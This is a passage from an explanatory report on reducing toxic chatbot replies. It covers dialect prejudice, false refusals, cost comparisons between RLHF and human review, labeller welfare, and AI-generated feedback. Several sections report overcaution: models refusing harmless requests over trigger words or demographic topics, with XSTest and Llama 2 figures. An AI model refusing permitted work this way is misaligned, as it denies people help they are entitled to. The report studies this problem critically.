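Three training methods, including DPO and RLOO, left the shape of that curve almost unchanged for dialect, while the curve for explicit racial labels moved more. Training for three passes instead of one did not help, nor did using other preference datasets or starting from a different model, Mistral 7B. The researchers also translated the comparisons into African American English, in case the models had seen too little of it, but the overall pattern persisted. Doing SFT first made the scores even harder to shift.

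Llama 3's bias also looked different from GPT-3.5's. It associated both very unflattering and very flattering traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. The finding that holds up is therefore that preference training hardly changes the traits a model already associates with a dialect, and these may not all be negative.

More recent models still show the problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap grew when a model was given both versions side by side, as it might be when ranking job applicants. It grew again when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and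 colleagues found that models are more favourable when the group is explicit, but their prompts named Black people rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained their models to speak well of Black people without extending that training to dialect names.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the prejudice directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to give each African American English tweet the same scores it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared two tweets. Even so, this targeted training did more to reduce prejudice than general preference training had in the study by Barnhart and colleagues.

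### Harmless requests refused

Prejudice about dialect can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. A model that treats African American English as rude is likely to misclassify a harmless message as hostile and, if trained to avoid toxicity, may decline to answer or reply with a warning. Reward models can add to this problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which they were about 4% less accurate on text in African American English and tended to prefer replies in what its researchers call White Mainstream English.

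A more general cause of false refusals is the conflict that Bai and colleagues found between helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Refusing scores well on nearly every hostile prompt and scores poorly only on harmless prompts that resemble hostile ones. If the training data contains few of these harmless prompts, the model loses almost no reward by refusing them.

Harmless requests that models refuse often resemble dangerous ones only in their vocabulary. Touvron and colleagues measured false refusals in Llama 2-Chat on ordinary requests and on 210 borderline prompts that looked dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The model refused about 0.05% of the ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on the borderline prompts, where the model had trouble with words like "bomb" and "kill". Both rates rose as Meta added more safety examples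 to the training data.

The average refusal rate over ordinary traffic is therefore a poor measure of how refusals affect the people most likely to meet them. Someone who asks for recipes and travel tips may never be refused, but a forum moderator who asks whether a phrase is a slur, or a teenager who quotes a bully's messages and asks how to answer them, frequently sends borderline prompts.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings ("kill" a computer process), figures of speech, definitions, historical events and questions about discrimination against invented groups. Another 200 prompts resemble the safe ones but are unsafe, so a model can't do well on the whole test by complying with everything. Llama 2-Chat, with Meta's standard instructions, refused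 38% of the safe prompts outright. Without those instructions the figure fell to 14%, so much of the excess caution came from the instructions rather than from training. Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the false refusals to an exaggerated response to particular words, which is also the weakness of banned-word lists.

In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) wrote non-toxic prompts about different demographic groups and classified Llama 2-Chat's responses. The model gave up more helpfulness for safety with some groups than with others. Someone asking an innocent question about one of those groups could get a warning where another user would get an answer. They call this a quality-of-service harm, because the model works less well for some people without insulting anyone. Safeguards meant to keep a model from demeaning minorities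 can therefore make the model less useful to them.

These results describe models from 2023, but they still show what a developer has to measure. Llama 2-Chat scored 0.01% for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts and refused more than a third of *XSTest*'s safe prompts. Both figures are needed to judge the model fairly.

### Reducing both errors

Making a model more cautious across the board reduces toxic replies but increases refusals of harmless requests, and making it less cautious has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, developers have to make the model better at telling hostile requests from harmless ones, or give it a better option than complying or refusing.

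Developers can start by including pairs of prompts in the training data that share a frightening word, one hostile and one innocent. Labellers would rank a straightforward answer to the innocent prompt above a refusal, so refusing would earn less reward and the model would learn that the word alone doesn't make a request harmful. Meta made a similar choice at a later stage of training Llama 2-Chat. When it trained the model on answers written under an extra safety instruction, it used such an answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original, partly because the instruction could make the model refuse requests it should answer.

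Separate rewards for safety and helpfulness also discourage needless refusals. Under Meta's rule, a civil refusal of an untagged prompt earned little, because only its helpfulness counted. Refusal would still be rewarded if a harmless prompt was wrongly tagged as risky, so the rule depends on accurate tagging. In Dai and colleagues' method, further refusals bring little benefit once the average harmfulness score is within the limit. Developers can also reward replies for following written rules, such as not lecturing the user when refusing.

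OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025, a training method that judges the model's reply instead of the user's request (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). A choice between only complying and refusing works badly when the same words could come from a harasser or a moderator. Training penalises replies that break the content policy, more heavily for worse violations. Among replies that keep to the policy, it rewards the most helpful, and a refusal can earn some of that reward by offering a useful alternative.

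Suppose a developer scores each reply to a request for a cruel joke about old people from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. The cruel joke might get 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a product of 0. A bare refusal might get 1 and 0.1, for a product of 0.1, while a gentle joke about lost glasses might get 1 and 0.7, for a product of 0.7. If training only checked whether the model had refused, the bare refusal would get full marks and the gentle joke might get none.

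OpenAI reports that this training made models safer and considerably more helpful than training on refusals did, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with an earlier product. The remaining violations were also less serious. Safety improved most on requests that could serve good or bad ends, such as detailed questions about biology, and it isn't clear that the gains are as large for insults. Partial answers also make false refusals harder to count. If a moderator asks what a slur means and the model replies politely at length without defining it, the reply is unhelpful but isn't a refusal.

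### Both errors in 2026

In the latest figures, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the two can fall together. Greater caution alone can't explain this, because it would have led the model to refuse more harmless requests. But OpenAI made the comparison itself and didn't report hateful replies separately, and its earlier scores on difficult conversations about hate had not steadily improved.

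Neither measure would detect the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. A model can refuse to write a slur, answer every harmless question on a refusal test, and still rate a job applicant as less intelligent for writing in African American English. The models that Kondapally and colleagues tested date from 2024. To find out whether their successors do better, researchers would have to give them the same message in two dialects and compare the answers.

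## Human effort and cost compared with manual review

Manual review takes human effort every day because a chat model keeps producing new replies. RLHF also needs human judgements, but the developer pays for them once, and the trained model applies what it learned to every later reply. The claim that RLHF is more efficient rests only on this difference. It doesn't cover whether the trained model avoids everything a reviewer would have blocked, or how long the labels stay useful.

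### A worked example with assumed figures

If a service gives a million replies a day and a reviewer takes 30 seconds to read each one, reading them all takes 8,333 hours a day, the work of more than a thousand people. If the developer can train the model on 100,000 comparisons, and each takes a labeller two minutes, the labelling takes 3,333 hours in total, less than half of one day's reading.

Few companies would read every reply. Reviewing a random 1% would take 83 hours a day, so the 3,333 hours of labelling would equal 40 days of review. For a smaller service with 10,000 replies a day, reviewing 1% takes 50 minutes a day, and the labelling would equal almost eleven years of review. A company that small would do better to use a model that another developer has already trained, since many customers then share the cost of the labels.

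Reviewing a sample of replies shows how common toxic ones are, but it stops few of them from reaching users. If one reply in a thousand is toxic, the service gives 1,000 toxic replies a day. Reviewers of a 1% sample see about ten of them, and the other 990 reach users unread. If training cuts toxic replies by three-quarters, 250 a day remain. Reviewers who read every reply and recognised 90% of the toxic ones would let through only 100, but this would take 8,333 hours of work a day and delay every reply by at least half a minute.

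### Costs missing from the example

People often write the prompts used to collect comparisons for safety training. Before comparing replies from Llama 2-Chat, Meta's labellers had to write a prompt that might produce an unsafe one. Writing such a prompt probably takes longer than choosing between two replies.

Labels also go out of date. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report from their work at OpenAI that safety data needs costly relabelling when a company revises its rules or people start using the model differently. In the example, a developer who replaced all 100,000 comparisons every 40 days would spend as much time labelling as reading a 1% sample.

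Labellers need supervision as well. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits in which researchers checked a sample of the labels, looked for gaps in the instructions and explained the changes to the labellers. In one of their experiments, some labellers, who had not been told otherwise, preferred replies to suicidal users that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Correcting a mistake like that can mean discarding labels and paying for new ones.

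Mu and colleagues discovered a more serious problem only after training, when their first chat model refused every harmless request in the test. Experienced labellers had followed detailed guidelines to rate four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7. The researchers found that only a third of the harmless prompts had come with an example of a needless refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance was enough to ruin the training run, even though safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added refusals from a handwritten list of about 50 to the data and trained the model again.

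### InstructGPT's computing costs

The most precise published figures are for computing. Ouyang and colleagues measure it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs 10^15 calculations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and training it with PPO took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. Ouyang and colleagues add that the data collection and all the training runs, including experimental ones, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

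"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concludes that training existing models on human preferences is a better investment than building larger ones, because labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is a strong argument about general usefulness but a weaker one about toxicity. When the researchers told the largest models to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning produced almost all of the reduction in toxicity using 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, while reinforcement learning used 60 and reduced toxicity very little further.

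### Llama 2's written answers and comparisons

Touvron and colleagues say that reinforcement learning proved highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". They were comparing it with paying people to write example answers. Many on the team initially preferred written answers because each one gives the model more information than a single choice between two replies.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. In safety training, the model soon wrote more detailed safe replies than the average labeller did. Meta therefore stopped collecting written safety answers after a few thousand and had labellers only compare answers instead. Touvron and colleagues argue that training on written answers limits a model to the skill of the best writers and also teaches it the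 mistakes of the worst. People can often recognise the better of two answers even when they could not have written either.

This is a good reason to prefer comparisons, but Meta probably spent far more hours on them in total than on written answers, and got a better model as a result. It collected 27,540 written answers across all subjects and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons for every written answer. If a comparison takes two minutes, each written answer would have had to take more than an hour and 40 minutes for the totals to match.

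Touvron and colleagues also tested how much safety data a model needs. They trained six models, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety examples rose, the average safety score improved greatly and very unsafe replies gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

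The experiment suggests that a developer who wants to eliminate the worst replies needs more than a small sample of safety data. It is weaker evidence about how many comparisons RLHF needs, because the researchers trained the six models with supervised fine-tuning. Meta's own reward models also scored the replies, so an insult they failed to detect would not have counted against any of the six.

More safety data also led to more false refusals. According to *Llama 2 follow-up*, a July 2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Meta found that its model refused up to 27% of prompts that only looked dangerous. If a service's users often send such prompts, extra safety labels could lead to more complaints.

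The same post estimates that Meta paid about $8 million for its preference data. The author first estimated about $20 million, then corrected the figure because each conversation contained about four turns. He estimated that the whole project cost between $20 million and $45 million. These are an outsider's guesses, and the large correction shows that they are rough.

If $8 million is right, each comparison cost about $5.60. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that would pay for more than 22 minutes of work, compared with two minutes in the example. Much of the difference could come from the labelling companies' overheads and the time spent writing prompts, holding conversations of several turns and checking the results. The same money would pay for about 533,000 hours of reviewing, enough to read every reply in the example for 64 days. RLHF is still cheaper than a year of full review, but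 by much less than in the simple calculation. Most of the money went on making the model helpful, so counting all of it would overstate the cost of reducing toxic replies.

The cost arguments for InstructGPT and Llama 2 compare RLHF with larger-scale pretraining and with training on human-written answers. Neither includes the cost of having people review replies, so neither directly tests whether RLHF takes less work than manual review.

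### Testing and moderation after training

Developers still need people to test a model after training. For Llama 2, Meta recruited over 350 red teamers, including employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as law, civil rights and creative writing. They tested successive models over several months and recorded the type and degree of risk in each conversation. One tester found that early models would write harmful material when asked for it as a song, story or poem. Meta used such findings in later training, and each new model rejected on average 90% of the prompts that had drawn harmful replies from earlier ones.

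Meta also had people grade the finished models' replies to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Three raters graded each reply, which makes roughly 6,000 judgements per model. This number doesn't grow with the number of users, so testing preserves RLHF's main economic advantage over manual review. But a company has to repeat the testing whenever it releases a new model.

In 2024, researchers at MIT said that manual checking of models does not scale. They were arguing for automated red teaming, in which one model learns to write prompts that provoke toxic replies from another, though people sometimes cite their statement as support for RLHF. Their tests still drew toxic replies from a chat model trained with human feedback. This supports automating the search for faults and is evidence that the search is still needed after RLHF.

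Few services would now have people read every reply or a random sample, because an automatic classifier can check every reply and send only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose the classifier in the worked example catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the million daily replies, it flags 900 toxic and 9,990 harmless ones, which take reviewers about 91 hours to read. Reading a 1% random sample takes 83 hours, but reviewers see only ten toxic replies.

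RLHF and this kind of review work well together. If training first reduces the toxic replies from 1,000 a day to 250, and the classifier still catches 90%, 25 reach users instead of 100. The reviewers save little time, however, and still need about 85 hours a day, because nearly everything they read is a false alarm. The classifier may also catch a smaller share after training, since the remaining toxic replies are likely to be sarcastic or politely worded.

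By 2026, automatic checks of this sort, such as OpenAI's separate safeguards, were a normal part of chat products. People still have to deal with their failures. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI staff had to find the cause, remove posts and answer for what had happened.

### Labellers' pay and exposure to abuse

Hours are an incomplete measure of human effort, because reading abusive text is harder on people than reading ordinary text. In January 2023, *TIME* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing company. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress.

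These workers were labelling text for a toxicity detector, which is a different task from comparing replies for RLHF. The report is therefore evidence about the harm to workers from building automatic moderation tools, including the classifiers that save reviewers' time. RLHF labellers can face similar material when a developer wants comparisons about toxicity, and some have to write abusive prompts themselves.

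RLHF can expose each worker to more toxic text than ordinary review does. About 44% of the replies in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe. At two minutes per comparison, a labeller would read about 210 unsafe replies in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer in the worked example would read 960 replies in the same time and find about one toxic reply. Many unsafe replies give dangerous instructions in polite language and are not abusive, but the difference is still very large.

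If 100,000 comparisons had the same proportions of safe and unsafe replies as Meta's, labellers would read 88,000 unsafe replies. Reviewers who read everything in the example would encounter that many toxic replies in 88 days, and would then keep encountering more. RLHF can reduce the total amount of abuse that people read over several years while concentrating it on a small group of labellers. A fair estimate of its cost would have to include decent pay, limits on hours and psychological support for that group.

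### Labels from a model instead of a person

Developers can reduce the number of human labels they need, and people's exposure to abuse, by having a language model compare replies. Reinforcement learning from this AI feedback is known as RLAIF. Anthropic introduced an influential version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judged which replies followed them better. Anthropic trained the assistant "without any human feedback labels for harms".

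Besides saving labour, Anthropic's researchers wanted a model that would explain its objections instead of evading the question, as their earlier assistant did. They also wanted anyone to be able to read the principles behind the model's behaviour. When they changed the objective, they could edit the list of principles without collecting new labels. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness, so only part of the human work disappeared.

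*Constitutional AI* did not directly test whether a model's labels are as good as people's. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran that test at Google. They took the conversations and pairs of replies that Bai and colleagues had collected, and had the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family choose the better reply in each pair. The procedure went as follows:

1. The researchers gave the labelling model instructions, the conversation and two numbered replies.
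2. They calculated the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2", and used these as the label. A label could therefore be 60% to 40% instead of a plain choice.
3. They repeated the question with the replies in the opposite order and averaged the results, because models tend to favour a reply for its position.

They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human choices, and used each to train a small chat model. Human evaluators judged 88% of the replies harmless after training with AI labels, 76% after training with human labels and 64% before either kind of training. Adjusting for reply length slightly widened the gap between the two methods. Evaluators found the two models about equally helpful.

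The AI labels gave a better result than the human ones, although the reward model trained on them was slightly worse at predicting people's choices about harm, at 69.7% compared with 72.1%. One possible explanation is that Bai and colleagues had given their workers little guidance on what counted as harmful, and a model that applies one standard consistently could produce better training labels than people who each apply their own. If so, the result shows an advantage over loosely instructed workers, and carefully trained ones might do better.

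Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The model estimate covers two questions of about 830 tokens each, with a short explanation from the model, at GPT-4's 2023 price. The human estimate is based on a person reading 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words. At these rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $6,000 with a model and $67,000 with people.

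Both prices come from a task in which the labeller compared summaries, and they exclude the cost of training people or setting up the system. The human price is far below the $5.60 per comparison implied by the estimate for Llama 2. A developer might therefore cut labelling costs by more than a factor of eleven, but would still need people to write or collect the conversations. Lee and colleagues reused conversations that Anthropic had already paid for.

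Cheaper labels also make misuse easier. Lee and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to train a model to produce hateful and abusive text. That person would no longer have to find labellers willing to reward abuse.

### Rules that a model can check

"Choose the less harmful reply" leaves a good deal to the judge. Mu and colleagues used more specific instructions. They broke OpenAI's rules into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

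total reward = reward model's score + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where each *p* is one of those probabilities and each *w* is a weight. The reward model in this formula had learned only from comparisons about helpfulness.

For example, a user might ask for a cruel joke about old people when the rules require a polite refusal. The reward model might give the joke 2.0, a polite refusal 0.5 and a refusal with a lecture 0.6. The grader's probability for each feature is multiplied by a weight and added to that score. The weights are −3 for forbidden content, +1 for refusing and −1 for criticising the user. If the grader assigns a 95% probability that the joke is forbidden, the joke's total falls to −0.85. If it assigns a 98% probability that the polite reply refuses, that reply's total rises to 1.48. The lecture gains 0.97 for refusing and loses 0.90 for criticising, so its total is 0.67. The replies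 are now in the order the rules require, although the reward model alone ranked the joke first.

Developers can fit the weights to data instead of choosing them by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies, including an ideal one, some flawed ones and one with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until better replies scored higher than worse ones by a clear margin. The adjustment took a few minutes on a laptop because there were only about 20 weights for each type of reply. The only human safety labels were for 518 replies, which the researchers marked themselves to improve the grader's instructions.

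The study compared three chat models. One learned only from helpfulness comparisons, one also learned from human safety labels, and one also learned from rules. The first two columns of results come from human evaluators. The last column comes from an automatic check of the models' replies to 790 unsafe prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT.

| Training | Safe replies, human evaluation | Harmless requests not refused | Safe replies to users' unsafe prompts |
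|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues emphasise that the rules best balanced the two kinds of error. The rules cut false refusals from about 15% to 3%. But human labels gave the safest model, which matters more to a developer mainly concerned with toxic replies. On the users' unsafe prompts, the rules left 4.0% of replies unsafe, compared with 0.2% for human labels. When measured with two other automatic tools, the difference was about fourfold instead of twentyfold. The tests covered erotic content, criminal advice and self-harm as well as hate speech, so they don't give a separate result for toxicity.

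This result differs from Google's, where AI labels produced the safer model, but the human labellers were also very different. OpenAI's labellers had detailed guidelines and months of practice, while the workers in the Google comparison had mostly followed their own ideas of harm. Well-trained labellers may still be better than AI at preventing harmful replies, but they are also the most expensive kind.

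Mu and colleagues also tried training a model with human labels for only 518 replies, and it did slightly worse on both safety and false refusals than the one trained with rules. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets, but it suggests that writing rules makes better use of a few hundred labels than training a reward model on them.

The saving depends on having a capable grader. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, compared with 43.8% for the smallest. The grader had also learned from human examples of helpful conversations. Human safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data in the comparison, so replacing them left nearly all the human comparisons in place.

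### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys treat AI feedback as an established part of training. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to supplement or replace human labels that are scarce, costly or inconsistent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical point of view, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost. Neither survey measures how many commercial developers use AI feedback, or for which kinds of reply.

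The main risk of AI feedback, according to the 2026 review, is that it replaces the probability that people would prefer one reply with the probability that a model would, so the result depends on how closely the two agree. For example, the model may be too confident. If people would split 60 to 40 between two replies, the best-fitting gap between the replies' rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the model is 99% sure, the gap becomes log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Training then pushes the chat model strongly towards one side of a question on which people are almost evenly divided, as they are on many questions about offensive humour.

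Bias is harder to notice. Forty labellers have different blind spots, so some of their errors cancel out, whereas a single model repeats the same error in every label. If it classifies African American English as rude, it will penalise that dialect throughout the 100,000 comparisons, and the chat model will learn to avoid or penalise it too. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify such biases. Mu and colleagues recommend measuring them and using some human data alongside the model's judgements.

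Researchers are therefore looking for ways to combine many cheap AI labels with a few good human ones. The 2026 review describes recent work that gives mathematical conditions under which such a mixture recovers people's real preferences. In an early attempt by Lee and colleagues, adding AI labels to human ones did not improve summaries. They suggested other arrangements, such as training with AI labels first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved model's replies.

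Another recent method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, avoids preference labels by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as the answer to an arithmetic problem. It offers little help with toxicity, because no program can settle whether a joke is demeaning. People have to set the standard and check from time to time that the judgments of the model applying it still match their own. Checking a sample of 1,000 replies at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.
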